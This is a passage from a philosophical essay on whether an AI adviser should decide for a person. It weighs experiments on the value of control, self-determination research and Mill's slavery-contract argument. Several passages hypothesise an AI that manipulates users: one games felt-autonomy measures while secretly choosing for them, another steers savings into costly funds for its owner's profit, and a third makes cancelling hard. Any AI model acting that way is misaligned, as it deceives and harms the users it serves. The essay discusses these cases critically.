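In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had people stake $20 on either their own answer to a quiz question or a partner's. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right, which let the researchers separate a preference for control from overconfidence. If participants had maximized their expected earnings based on these estimates, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices. They did so in 64.9%, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings. A 2012 draft of the paper put this loss at between $0.62 and $1.19. The most common premium for control was zero, and some people preferred to bet on their partner.

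Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, more directly removed the practical benefit of choosing. They asked 1,422 people online to choose between pairs of lotteries, adjusting one of the prizes until each person valued the two lotteries equally. Then they offered each person a choice between picking from that pair, usually for a price or a bonus, and letting a stranger pick. Because the person valued both lotteries equally, picking couldn't get her a better one. On average, people paid 5% of the expected value to choose for themselves, which was a few pence on lotteries worth around a pound. About 54% would pay to choose, and 27% would pay to have somebody else do it.

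The average premium fell by half when the alternative was a coin toss instead of a stranger. People may therefore be paying partly to keep another person out of their affairs, which would matter less if the chooser were a machine. But Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) tried to separate the motives for keeping control in France and Japan, and found that only self-reliance mattered significantly, not independence from others or power. A preference for relying on oneself would still apply if the alternative were an AI.

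In recent experiments, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025, *Delegating in the Age of AI*) had participants make hiring decisions and forecasts for money, and let them delegate these to an AI or a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did. They delegated more to the AI than to the human, which suggests that their reluctance came more from giving up the decision than from distrust of machines.

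How much people value control seems to depend on what is being decided. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, asked people to choose between a human expert and an algorithm, each of which would either act automatically or leave them the final say. For investments, the expected return mattered far more than the final say, which made no significant difference when people had a real pound to invest. For a hypothetical date, the final say mattered more than the difference in accuracy tested. On a seven-point preference scale, having the final say raised the algorithm's score by 1.7 points, while increasing the match's accuracy from 75% to 95% raised it by 1.3. On the crude assumption that preferences rise steadily with accuracy, the final say was worth about 26 percentage points of accuracy. But people with the final say can also turn down a bad match, so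 some of that value is practical.

Two other results are harder to interpret. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary from a Swiss economics institute, describes an experiment in which most people let an algorithm choose lotteries for them when it maximised expected winnings. Noticeably fewer did so when it tried to choose what they would have chosen. They may have doubted that it could predict their choices, or seen less point in delegating to an imitation of themselves. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiation, some people preferred an AI adviser to an AI that negotiated for them because they wanted to stay in control, apparently even when this reduced their earnings. The researchers call that finding suggestive. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) often described a similar compromise, in which an AI does much of a task and the person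 stays involved or keeps the final decision.

None of this proves that autonomy has intrinsic value. A person might pay to choose because choosing is fun, or because she would feel foolish if a stranger picked the losing lottery, and a hedonist can count both as pleasures and pains. Freundt and colleagues point out that their data can't distinguish a liking for choice from a dislike of leaving things to chance. The payments might also be mistakes. If people misjudge which job will suit them, they may also misjudge what control is worth. For the same reasons, the 27% who would pay to avoid choosing don't show that autonomy is bad for them. The payments matter more on a desire theory of wellbeing, since getting control is then good for Joan at least partly because she wants it.

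### How much weight the job example needs

Suppose these prices do measure what deciding for oneself is worth. Joan can expect 0.6*V* if she decides alone, and a premium of 5% to 17% of that is between 0.03*V* and 0.1*V*. That would justify giving up 3 to 10 percentage points of accuracy, but she would be giving up 30. Unless a career matters to her in a way that a lottery doesn't, the premium is too small to justify choosing alone.

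But if the adviser has to persuade her, then by the earlier figures she chooses well 85% of the time, against 90% if it overrides her, so she loses only 0.05*V* on average by keeping the final say. A premium of 5% is slightly too small to make up for that loss, but one of 8% is easily enough. So autonomy needs to be worth six times as much to justify ignoring the adviser as to justify refusing to let it overrule her.

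Enoch's example of an archer casts doubt on making this trade at all. A bullseye that comes from skill is a greater achievement than a fluke, but Enoch would find it fetishistic to accept a lower chance of hitting the target just to make a skilful hit more likely. If choosing a job is like that, Joan should take whichever route gets her the better job and be glad if it also uses her own judgment. The comparison fits her pension well, because the goal is already set, but it fits the dig less well, because in choosing it she is partly deciding what her goals are.

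Whether autonomy should count for more as the stakes rise depends on which kind of value it has. Suppose autonomy is a separate good worth a fixed 3 points to Joan, who is choosing between two jobs. If the better job is worth 5 points more to her than the other, the adviser's extra accuracy gains her 1.5 points, and she should decide alone. If the difference is 10 points, the gain from accuracy equals the value of autonomy. If it is 20, the gain is 6 points, and she should let the adviser decide. A fixed value therefore favors autonomy in small choices but not in large ones, which is roughly the reverse of what most defenders of autonomy want.

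Suppose instead that autonomy is a condition on other goods, so that a job somebody else chose is worth only a fraction *k* of what it would have been worth if Joan had chosen it. She should then decide alone when 0.6*V* is more than 0.9*kV*, which means when *k* is below two-thirds, however large the stakes *V* are. For a pension fund, *k* is surely close to 1, since the money buys the same things whoever picked the fund. For a marriage, it might be far lower. Bartling and colleagues found that people valued control more when more money was at stake, but the contrast between dates and investments suggests that the size of the stakes matters less than how personal the choice is.

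When the stakes are high, making a decision oneself can also reduce one's autonomy later. Suppose the worse job comes with a contract that would take later decisions out of Joan's hands, each as valuable to her as this one. Her chance of signing it is 10% if the adviser decides and 40% if she chooses alone. If the contract would take away four such decisions, choosing alone loses her an average of 1.2 more later decisions to keep this one, so even someone who cared only about her autonomy would prefer that the adviser decide. If she has its advice and the final say, her chance of signing is 15%, and the contract would have to take away more than twenty decisions before protecting her autonomy justified overruling her.

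## Using the psychological evidence on felt autonomy, motivation and wellbeing

Someone who doubts that autonomy has value in itself might still protect it if losing it makes people miserable or listless. Most of the evidence comes from research on *self-determination theory*, developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, which holds that people thrive when they satisfy three psychological needs. *Becoming who you are*, a review of the theory, describes these as autonomy, the desire to feel willing rather than controlled; competence, the need to feel effective; and relatedness, the need to feel valued by other people. Deci and Ryan therefore use "autonomy" to mean felt autonomy.

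### From pressure to endorsement

Self-determination theory places people's reasons for acting on a scale, which *A meta-analysis of self-determination theory-informed intervention studies in the health domain* (Ntoumanis, Ng and colleagues, 2020) sets out in detail. Suppose Joan takes the office job on her adviser's recommendation. Her motivation is *external* if she takes it for a signing bonus, and *introjected* if she would feel stupid ignoring a system with such a good record. It is *identified* if she thinks a secure pension is worth having, and *integrated* if the job also fits her idea of who she is. It is *intrinsic* if she takes the job because she enjoys insurance work. Researchers usually count external and introjected motivation as controlled and the rest as autonomous.

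So Joan could accept the same advice for different reasons, and the adviser affects which one she acts on. An adviser that keeps reminding her how often it has been right may lead her to take the better job, but for a controlled reason.

Felt autonomy is also different from independence. Joan could consult the adviser about everything and still act willingly, because she agrees with its reasons. Or she could reject all its advice because she feels compelled to prove to her mother that she needs nobody. *Self-Determination as a Psychological and Positive Youth Development Construct* also distinguishes the need for autonomy from freedom of choice. So by the theory's own account, evidence that felt autonomy is good for people doesn't by itself show that they should make more of their own decisions.

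Psychologists measure felt autonomy by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "My choices are based on my true interests and values". Newer questionnaires also include statements about frustration, such as "I feel pressured to do many things", because being thwarted seems to differ from merely being unsatisfied. A woman who doesn't identify with her job may lack enthusiasm for it, while one whose employer watches and controls her may become stressed or depressed. Evaluators of an AI adviser should probably ask about both satisfaction and frustration, since nagging could do harm that questions about satisfaction would miss.

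### Wellbeing across countries

*General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being* (Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda, 2017) combined 36 samples from the United States and East Asia, with 12,906 people. Felt autonomy correlated with wellbeing at 0.46, so each statistically accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.48 in the American samples and 0.43 in the East Asian ones. That gap could easily be chance, but the analysis had only a 41% probability of detecting a small cultural difference if there was one. Correlations in individual samples ranged from 0.10 to 0.71. Most participants were young, with an average age of about 23.

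All of these studies relied on self-report, so a cheerful person may have scored high on both sets of questions. The causation could also run the other way, or money and good health could make people both freer and happier. The analysis also didn't separate autonomy from the other two needs. Ntoumanis and colleagues describe an earlier synthesis of health studies that did separate them, in which competence predicted autonomous motivation much more strongly than felt autonomy did (0.35 against 0.13).

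Larger collections of studies show similar results. Slemp, Field and Ryan (2024) analysed 881 samples with 443,556 people. Support from others for the three needs was strongly associated with wellbeing and more weakly with performance, and the pattern was broadly stable across cultures. Vite, Patall and Chen (2024) found that among young people the link between felt autonomy and wellbeing was stronger in more collectivist countries, the opposite of what you would expect if valuing autonomy were a Western preference. The link with ill-being, however, was stronger in the US and Canada than in East Asia or Europe. These findings are also correlational, so even with large samples they don't establish the direction of causation.

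### Trials that tried to raise felt autonomy

Experiments give better evidence of causation. Ntoumanis and colleagues combined 73 studies, 58 of them randomised, with 30,088 participants. The studies tested programs based on self-determination theory that aimed to help people exercise, eat better or stop smoking. The programs typically trained someone, such as a health practitioner, to offer choices, explain the reasons for a recommendation and acknowledge how the patient felt about it.

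By the end of the programs, felt autonomy was 0.37 standard deviations higher among participants than in the comparison groups, so the average participant felt more autonomous than roughly 64% of people in those groups. Healthy behavior was 0.45 standard deviations higher at the end and 0.28 higher at the last follow-up. Psychological health was 0.29 standard deviations higher at the end but only 0.14 higher at follow-up, a difference too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

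Even these modest figures may be too high, because Ntoumanis and colleagues found signs that small studies had inflated the results for behavior and psychological health. Sheeran, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Self-determination theory interventions for health behavior change*, used only randomised trials and found an effect on behavior of 0.23, or at least 0.15 after correcting for such biases.

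The programs also supported competence and relatedness, so we can't credit the whole effect to autonomy. Ntoumanis and colleagues compared programs with and without each technique to find out which ones mattered. Offering choices made no clear difference to psychological health. Programs that avoided controlling language had effects 0.44 standard deviations larger. Giving people a reason for the recommendation also seemed to help, but programs that did this often presented information through a credible source too, which may have been the real cause. With only 22 studies and dozens of techniques, some would stand out by luck. Still, the result suggests that how an adviser talks to Joan could matter to her as much as the number of options it lists.

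In the earlier example, satisfaction with digs had a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale, so an effect of 0.29 standard deviations would be roughly 0.6 points and one of 0.14 roughly 0.3. If the office would make Joan two points happier than the dig, a gain of 0.3 to 0.6 points couldn't justify leaving her in the worse job. But she could have both benefits if the adviser can recommend the office in a way that leaves her feeling free to refuse. The comparison may also understate the harm of overruling her, because these programs added support and didn't take decisions away from anyone.

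### What happens when people get a choice

*The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes* (Patall, Cooper and Robinson, 2008) combined 41 studies in which some people chose a task, or some feature of it, and others did not. Choosing raised intrinsic motivation by 0.30 standard deviations, or 0.21 to 0.24 after a correction for missing studies. It also improved performance and made people feel more competent, though it had no clear effect on how much they later learned. The benefit disappeared when people received a reward for the task that was separate from the choice, which is a reason to doubt that these results apply to paid work.

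Trivial choices, which had nothing to do with the learning, had the largest effect, raising motivation by 0.59 standard deviations. In one of the studies, for example, children playing a mathematics game chose details of the fantasy story around it. Choosing between whole activities raised motivation by 0.16 standard deviations, but the gap was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for other differences between studies. If the gap is real, one possible explanation is that important choices are tiring.

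Merely being told that their preferences count can also make people enjoy an activity more. In a small study from 1995, 34 people took an aerobics class. Half had rated pieces of music beforehand and were told that the class would use music reflecting the group's preferences. The other half heard the same music without that explanation. Those who believed they had influenced the music enjoyed the class about one standard deviation more.

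Only one study in the collection tested something like an adviser's recommendation. It compared people who chose freely with people who chose after the experimenter had given them reasons or incentives to pick a particular option. The free choosers were slightly less interested in the task, although with 80 participants the difference could be due to chance. Pressure may still reduce motivation. Patall and colleagues describe experiments by Moller, Deci and Ryan (2006) in which people persisted less at a later task if the experimenter had subtly pushed them toward one option, but not if they had chosen freely. An adviser can therefore make a case for the office without necessarily reducing Joan's motivation, but it should avoid making her feel that only one answer is acceptable.

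### Plants and visitors in nursing homes

*The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged* (Langer and Rodin, 1976) describes a famous experiment on control, involving 91 residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home. On one floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for their own lives. They could choose a plant to look after and which night to watch a film. On the other floor, he stressed that the staff were responsible for them. Nurses watered their plants, and the staff chose their film night. Three weeks later, combined ratings by residents, nurses and interviewers showed improvement in 93% of the first group and 21% of the second.

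Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 people given more responsibility had died, compared with 13 of the 44 others. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about 9% of the time even if the treatment did nothing, so the deaths don't prove that control prolongs life, though people often cite them as proof. Langer and Rodin also assigned whole floors rather than individuals to each treatment, so other differences between the floors could have contributed to the gap.

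Around the same time, Richard Schulz divided 40 residents of a retirement home into four groups of ten and arranged for students to visit three of the groups. Residents in the first group decided when the student came and for how long. Those in the second had no say but knew the schedule in advance, and those in the third received unannounced visits. Residents who controlled the visits and residents who only knew the schedule both did better than those with unannounced visits or none. Some of what people gain from control may therefore be predictability, which a system that ran Joan's life could give her by publishing its plans.

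The students eventually stopped visiting. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) followed the residents for up to three and a half years and reported the results in *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions*. The people who had controlled or predicted their visits declined in health and zest for life, while the others stayed about the same. Losing the company can't fully explain the decline, because the residents with unannounced visits lost it too.

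With ten people in a group, a few illnesses could change the result, so it would be rash to base a policy on it. But it raises the possibility, which the trials of support didn't test, that taking control away could leave people worse off than never offering it. A developer who lets users make their own choices for two years and then releases a version that decides for them should not assume that users will be as well off as they were at the start. The same caution applies to shutting down an adviser that people have arranged their lives around.

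### When someone trusted chooses

In *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999), Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper found that some people do best when somebody else decides. Children aged seven to nine worked on puzzles that they had picked or that they were told the experimenter or their mother had picked for them. Anglo American children spent far more of their free time on the puzzles when they had made the choice. Asian American children also preferred their own choice to the experimenter's, by 1.15 standard deviations. But they worked most when they believed their mother had chosen, 1.06 standard deviations more than when they made the choice. A second study found a similar pattern when the choice came from the children's peers.

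These effects are very large for psychology, and each comparison involved only about 35 children. Patall and colleagues treated several of the results as outliers and scaled them down. Their collection included seven samples in which someone important to the participant had made the choice. Across these, motivation was 0.59 standard deviations higher when participants chose for themselves, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 1.54. So having a trusted person choose could be much worse for motivation than choosing for oneself, or somewhat better.

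Some critics of self-determination theory take the study as evidence that autonomy matters less outside the West. The theory's defenders can reply that a child may wholeheartedly embrace her mother's choice and so feel autonomous without having chosen. Choosing may also mean different things in different places. *Let your preference be your guide* (Savani, Markus and Conner, 2008) found that middle-class Indians' choices followed their personal preferences less closely than North Americans' did. The defenders' reply is reasonable, but if felt autonomy is compatible with someone else choosing, a developer can't use its benefits to decide who should choose.

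The study suggests that a trusted AI adviser could decide for people without reducing their motivation. Some users might work harder at the office job *because* the adviser picked it, while others would resent the help. A developer shouldn't guess a user's reaction from their ethnicity when the system could ask.

The study also gives a reason for caution about treating users' high motivation as evidence that an AI has earned their trust. The children in the comparison groups received puzzles that matched those the first group had picked, so the groups differed in who they believed had chosen. A child's trust in her mother rests on years of care. An AI could earn similar trust through years of good advice, but it could also produce the same increase in effort with a warm voice and a false claim about where its recommendation came from.

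### Experiments with AI

Few experiments have measured felt autonomy when an AI advises people on their own lives, and most of the related evidence comes from work and study. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* compared ways of dividing writing between people and AI. Giving people a passive role in the early creative stage could lower their satisfaction and the quality of the work, and these effects may be worse for better writers. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research in which employees found their work more meaningful when they took part in decisions and stayed accountable for the results.

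In focus groups reported in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students called the work they had done by relying on AI empty and hollow. The researchers suggest that relying on AI had thwarted the students' needs for autonomy and competence, but only as a hypothesis, because they did not measure motivation with a validated scale.

AI can also raise motivation. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites experiments in which students were more motivated with AI-assisted teaching than with conventional methods. It suggests this was partly because personalised feedback made the tasks more manageable. These findings can be compatible, because an AI that helps someone do a task may make her feel more competent, while one that does the interesting part for her may have the opposite effect. We don't know whether either result applies to choosing a job or a home,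 because people value having these things as well as the process of choosing them.

*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025) comes closer to Joan's situation. The study let people consult AI-generated versions of their future selves about life decisions, and examined whether this could reduce their inner conflict while preserving autonomy. The future selves influenced what people decided. Suppose an older, simulated Joan talks her out of the dig, and she reports as strong a sense of agency as before. Good advice and skilful steering could both produce that result.

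To tell them apart, researchers have to know what the AI was trying to do. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) gave some participants an agent designed to manipulate them. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the agent had been helpful and checked people's comments for suspicion of an ulterior motive. Comparing those answers with people's choices is more informative than looking at either alone, because a manipulated person who calls the agent helpful hasn't felt anything wrong.

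Less direct measures of agency don't solve this problem. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026), people pressed a key to instruct a computer and then estimated how much time had passed between events. Psychologists use such estimates because people tend to judge the gap between an action and its result as shorter when they feel they caused the result. This method doesn't require people to describe their feelings, but it still measures a feeling.

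### Feeling free while someone else steers

*AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026), a position paper on AI in education, warns that tools that feel empowering can shift control from the learner to the tool. It draws on an account of agency that requires both the opportunity to choose and the ability to make good decisions and carry them out. A questionnaire about felt autonomy does not measure that ability.

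The gap would become dangerous if a developer trained an adviser to raise felt autonomy scores. Patall and colleagues' results suggest how such an adviser might succeed. It could let Joan choose its voice, its screen color and the order in which it presents her options. It could then ask her to rate a few employers, choose a job for her and tell her that the choice reflects her preferences. If small choices lift her mood more than large ones, this adviser would score higher than one that left her to decide between two difficult offers, even though it had made the only important decision for her.

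Better questionnaires wouldn't remove the difficulty. A trial could compare three groups of people facing a minor choice, such as which weekend course to take, who have all agreed that the researchers may deceive them. In the first group, people hear the adviser's case and decide. In the second, the adviser decides and explains why. In the third, people believe that they are deciding, but the adviser has arranged the options so that nearly everyone picks the course it has selected. If the deception works, the third group will report as much felt autonomy as the first, and whatever benefits come from that feeling will be equal too. The trial could show that openly taking over a decision hurts people, but not that secretly taking it over does, unless people found out or the courses turned out badly.

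So a welfarist can accept all this research and still see no reason to give Joan a decision right, as long as she never finds out. To answer the welfarist, a defender of decision rights must appeal to the moral arguments about who may decide, the risk of a captured adviser, or the value of really governing one's own life.

The evidence is good enough for designers to adopt some fairly easy practices. The adviser should explain its recommendations, acknowledge what Joan would be giving up, avoid words like "must" and "should", and help her feel capable of handling the decision. It should let her take an active part in choices she cares about without making her choose everything, and ask how much help she wants. The benefits are probably small, but most of these practices don't make the advice less accurate.

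Measures of felt autonomy are more useful for detecting problems than for ruling them out. If users report feeling pressured, the designer has good reason to change the system, but even when they report feeling free, the designer still has to check whether the adviser showed them the real options, whether they could have refused its recommendation, and whether they can still make that kind of choice without it.

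## Responding when a person asks an AI to run their life

Until now Joan has wanted to make her own decisions, and the question was whether an adviser with better judgment could overrule her. Suppose that after three years of good advice, she is tired of deciding. She tells the adviser to choose her job, flat and friends from now on, manage her savings, and just let her know where to be. If the adviser refuses for her own good, it overrides her choice.

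### Mill's slavery contract

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill considers an extreme version of this request, in which someone sells himself into slavery. Such a contract was void in England and most other countries he called civilised. Mill agreed with the law, arguing that the principle of freedom can't require that anyone be "free not to be free". He says other people should leave a person's voluntary acts alone out of regard for that person's liberty, and that a person's choice is evidence that he finds what he chose desirable, or at least bearable. But someone who sells himself uses his liberty once to give up every later use of it, which defeats the purpose of leaving the choice to him. Remaining a slave is then no evidence that he can bear it, because he can't leave.

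Mill's view that the law shouldn't enforce a contract to sell oneself into slavery puzzles readers, because *On Liberty* also says that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to interfere with him. The contract mainly harms the seller, who might be sane, well informed and keen to sign, perhaps to pay for his daughter's operation. If the law may override his decision in order to protect his later freedom, it could apparently ban heroin for the same reason. Mill saw that his reasons applied far beyond slavery. He added only that life constantly requires people to accept some limits on their freedom, and he didn't say how much a person may give up. Critics have called him inconsistent, or accused him of secretly valuing autonomy above happiness. *Autonomy, slavery, and Mill's critique of paternalism* (Fuchs, 2001) defends him as a consistent utilitarian.

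### Explanations of the exception

Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), thinks Mill's utilitarian arguments can't support a near-absolute ban on paternalism. He finds a different argument in Mill's passage on selling oneself into slavery. On his reading, the law voids such a contract to preserve the seller's liberty to make future choices, so paternalism is acceptable when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person it restricts. He thinks laws requiring seatbelts and motorcycle helmets pass this test.

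Dworkin's principle would give an adviser a reason to refuse Joan's request, since letting it run her life leaves her with fewer choices. But it would also give the adviser a reason to overrule her whenever her own decision would limit her later choices, as taking a job with a restrictive contract might. So a developer who relies on this principle to refuse total management also accepts much of the argument for imposing it.

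Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus paternalism*, rejects that step by distinguishing freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, the right to make voluntary choices about one's own affairs and take responsibility for them. Interference might leave Joan with more options later, but it always takes a decision away from her. Arneson also argues that a choice can be voluntary without being calm or rational, because an impulsive choice may express a person's settled character. So the adviser can't dismiss Joan's request just because she made it in a temper. However, this view makes it hard to justify forbidding the slavery contract for the seller's sake.

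Feinberg accepts that consequence in principle. He thinks a sovereign person could give up her sovereignty, just as a sovereign state can merge itself into another. According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg opposes using the criminal law to protect people from their own sufficiently voluntary choices. But he also thinks that hardly anyone would choose slavery voluntarily, that tests of voluntariness would sometimes fail, and that a mistake would be terrible. The state may therefore presume that no slavery contract is voluntary. This reasoning is weaker for requests that are more ordinary and easier to undo, such as asking someone else to choose dinner, which plenty of sane people would like.

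Another possibility is that the principle of freedom doesn't cover an act that ends freedom, the idea behind the title of Archard's *Freedom Not to be Free* (1990). If so, voiding a slavery contract overrides nothing the seller was entitled to. But this reasoning is hard to limit. *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?* (Sneddon, 2001) describes how Richard Doerflinger uses the slavery contract to argue against assisted suicide, which many defenders of autonomy support.

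Sneddon distinguishes shallow autonomy, which is making a particular choice autonomously, from deep autonomy, which is being a person who rules herself. He thinks others may limit shallow autonomy to protect deep autonomy. Joan's request is an autonomous choice, but if the adviser carried it out in full, she would no longer rule herself. The distinction describes this conflict well, but somebody still has to judge how much delegation is too much, and people who judge this for Joan may get it wrong.

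In *The Inalienability of Autonomy* (1984), Arthur Kuflik asks whether anyone can give away their autonomy. He argues that someone who promises to obey every order remains morally responsible for what she does under orders, so she can't be bound by a promise to stop judging those orders. In *Computers in Control* (1999), he applies this to machines, arguing that autonomous people can reasonably defer to greater expertise, human or computer, but can't reasonably give up oversight of it. They have to check from time to time that the expert is doing what they authorised, and be ready to withdraw the authority if it isn't.

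The simplest explanation comes from Pomona College's lecture notes on Dworkin, which point out that members of a society may not want to take part in enforcing wicked contracts, and could refuse even if paternalism were always wrong. Under the law Mill discusses, a man can still do whatever his neighbor tells him every day of his life, but he can't be forced to continue once he wants to stop. Combined with Kuflik's view, this suggests that an adviser may follow Joan's instruction to decide things for her, but should never treat it as binding on her.

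### How far delegation resembles slavery

Both arrangements begin with consent, and Joan's may be better informed because she has had three years to judge the adviser's performance. But the adviser may also have encouraged her to ask. Mill thought people should be free to advise others to do anything those others are free to do, and had doubts only when the adviser profits from the advice.

A master may command anything, whereas Joan can let the AI choose her lunch and still make every other decision herself. But a hundred small requests like this could leave the AI managing her whole life, even if she never asks it to.

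A master also has interests of his own, and the slave works for them. Joan's adviser may likewise serve its owner's interests. Erler and Müller (2025) also describe this risk in *AI as IA*. Even an honest company earns more if Joan keeps her subscription, so it has a reason to make leaving hard.

The analogy with slavery is weakest on enforcement. Slavery depends on courts and people who catch runaways, but nobody brings Joan back if she closes her account. Other people could still make leaving hard without meaning to, for instance if landlords and employers dealt only with applicants' software. Kate Devlin of King's College London argues that meaningful consent to AI includes being able to opt out where it matters.

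Mill's point about evidence supports delegation here because Joan can stop at any time. Each month that she could cancel but doesn't is some evidence that the arrangement suits her, whereas a slave's staying is no such evidence because a slave can't leave.

That evidence is only as good as her ability to leave. After ten years she may not know which bank holds her savings, why she moved to Leeds or how to compare two job offers. The adviser may have chosen most of her friends. She may have come to want whatever it picks, like the wearers in Scott Alexander's story of the Whispering Earring, who can no longer do without its advice. She can still cancel the service, but her staying is now almost as uninformative as the slave's.

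Someone who equates freedom with the absence of interference would miss this change. By that standard, Joan is as free in the tenth year as in the first, because the adviser has never stopped her from doing anything. Lovett's *Mill on consensual domination* attributes roughly this conception of freedom to Mill, but Mill's argument about slavery is more useful here because it addresses what we can infer from her staying. That argument counts against delegation once she can no longer resume making her own decisions, and a developer can't tell from her original request whether she still can.

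### The right not to choose

The opposite mistake is to make people choose when they don't want to. In *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, Sunstein argues that institutions that insist on active choice often override people's wishes and may damage their autonomy and welfare. Each forced choice also uses up some of a person's limited attention. If Joan asks for a restaurant and the adviser makes her rank her values first for her own good, it is being paternalistic. Sunstein points out that such insistence may even violate Mill's own principle.

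A developer can reply that declining to run Joan's life doesn't interfere with her, because she can ask a different AI, or her mother. That reply works for a developer that refuses because it doesn't want the power or the liability. But a developer that refuses because it believes Joan can't judge what is good for her shows the same disrespect that Groll found in overruling people. If every large developer refused for that reason, the effect on her would be much like a ban.

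Some philosophers are more positive about outsourcing. John Danaher's *Toward an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018) examines the objections that AI assistants make people less capable, less autonomous and worse at personal relationships, and finds none decisive in general. Much depends on whether a task matters for its result, like booking a flight, or mostly for the act of doing it, like writing to a grieving friend.

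Erler and Müller describe AI advisers as the next step after satellite navigation and the internet. People already pay coaches and financial advisers to help them become happier, healthier or richer. Erler and Müller see no clear reason why advice about these goals should need more complex reasoning than good moral advice. In one proposal they discuss, the user supplies her values and the AI works out what they imply. In another, the AI questions her as Socrates might, to make her think harder. The first saves her more effort and still lets her choose her own aims. Erler and Müller suggest that certification could guard against bad or self-serving advisers, and that an adviser should always justify its recommendations in detail.

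Delegating can also help people direct their own lives. Joan might hand over her shopping to have time to think about the dig. Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), argues that a person who wants the discipline of a monastery or an army isn't less autonomous just for wanting it. These are good reasons to accept most requests to delegate, but not to make the delegation permanent, because a person who has a right not to choose also has a right to start choosing again.

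### How much control people say they would hand over

Few people currently want what Joan is asking for. In a Censuswide poll of 2,000 UK adults, reported by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA in *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026), 34% would give an AI agent no control over their lives, 27% preferred an agent that prepares actions and waits for approval, and 23% preferred one that handles routine tasks but asks before important steps. Younger adults were more willing, and 20% of those aged 25 to 34 would be comfortable with a high level of control.

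People's willingness to let an AI act for them depends heavily on the task. *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks* (Ingham, 2026) reports that few would let it move their savings or trade investments. In an undated poll by the survey company Cint, about 30% of people in the UK and the US said they would let an AI manage their financial planning, but only 8% in the UK and 11% in the US would let it choose a child's school. Only 23% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they trust AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions.

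People also care about being able to intervene. The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed more than a thousand people across several regions for *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*. About eight in ten preferred a system that asks before acting in high-stakes matters, even if that makes it slower. They also wanted mistakes to be easy to undo.

Quinnipiac University (2026) found that most Americans would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI were proven more accurate. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist there, attributes this to distrust. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* discusses an argument for autonomy that appeals to another possible explanation, people's wish to make their own choices even when they believe others would choose better. The scan question doesn't help us choose between these explanations, because a doctor who reads your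 scan is also making the judgment for you.

These attitudes may not last. When YouGov polled 1,126 US adults in June 2026, 52% of those who used AI at least daily said they would definitely or probably let it negotiate a major purchase without oversight, compared with 8% of those who never used it. Using AI may make people more willing to delegate, or people who were already willing to delegate may use it more. Either way, polls of the general public are a poor guide to what someone will ask for after three years of good advice. They are more useful for setting defaults, and they support one in which the adviser does the preparation and waits for approval before acting, unless the user tells it otherwise.

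### A procedure for judging a request

Mill's chapter is more useful for ordinary delegation than the slavery passage suggests. He thought people should have some liberty to withdraw from almost any agreement that isn't about money. He cites Wilhelm von Humboldt, who wanted agreements for personal services to lapse after a limited time and thought either spouse should be able to end a marriage simply by declaring it over. Mill replied that this was too simple, because people acquire obligations when they encourage someone to build plans around them, and when they become parents. An adviser could turn these points and Kuflik's into five questions.

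1. **What is Joan handing over?** She might delegate the means to an aim she has stated, or the aim itself. The adviser should also add the request to everything she has already delegated.
2. **For how long?** The arrangement should expire unless she renews it, and grow in stages. Even the Catholic Church, which accepts lifelong vows of obedience, requires at least a year as a novice and three years under temporary vows first. If Joan wants the adviser to hold her to a decision, as gamblers do when they ask a casino to bar them, the commitment should be narrow and have an end date.
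3. **How will she review it?** She needs a standard that the adviser didn't set and information that doesn't come only from the adviser.
4. **Could she take it back?** Asking her isn't enough, because people may overestimate what they can still do. She could make the decision herself once in a while, and she should keep her own passwords and records.
5. **Who else does it affect?** Joan can't delegate decisions that belong to other people. She may also have to answer for the results. According to InternetUA, the lawyer Jonathan Armstrong expects that users will usually be responsible for what their AI does, even when it surprises them.

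The adviser doesn't need to ask Joan all these questions. For small requests, it can work out the answers itself and then help. It should ask more when the stakes are high, when the decision is hard to reverse, or when the request seems to come from despair or pressure from someone else. This follows Feinberg's reasoning about voluntariness without presuming that everyone who wants help is confused.

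How often Joan reviews her adviser can decide whether delegation is worthwhile. Suppose she gains £300 a year by delegating her investments, but each year there is a 5% chance that the adviser starts steering her into expensive funds. She then loses £2,000 a year, instead of gaining £300, until her next review. If she reviews every year, she would spend about 2.5% of the time in bad funds and come out about £240 a year ahead. If she reviews every ten years, she would spend about 22% of the time in them and lose about £200 a year. On these invented figures, delegation stops paying if she goes much more than five years between reviews. If she can never leave, delegation will almost certainly lose her money eventually.

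### "Choose my meals and pension fund"

The adviser can agree to handle Joan's meals straight away. She tells it what she likes, what she is allergic to and how much she wants to spend. She can judge its choices every time she eats, and she can cook for herself whenever she likes. If other people eat with her, it should ask about them too. The main exception would be a user whose messages suggest an eating disorder, for whom handing over meals may be part of the illness.

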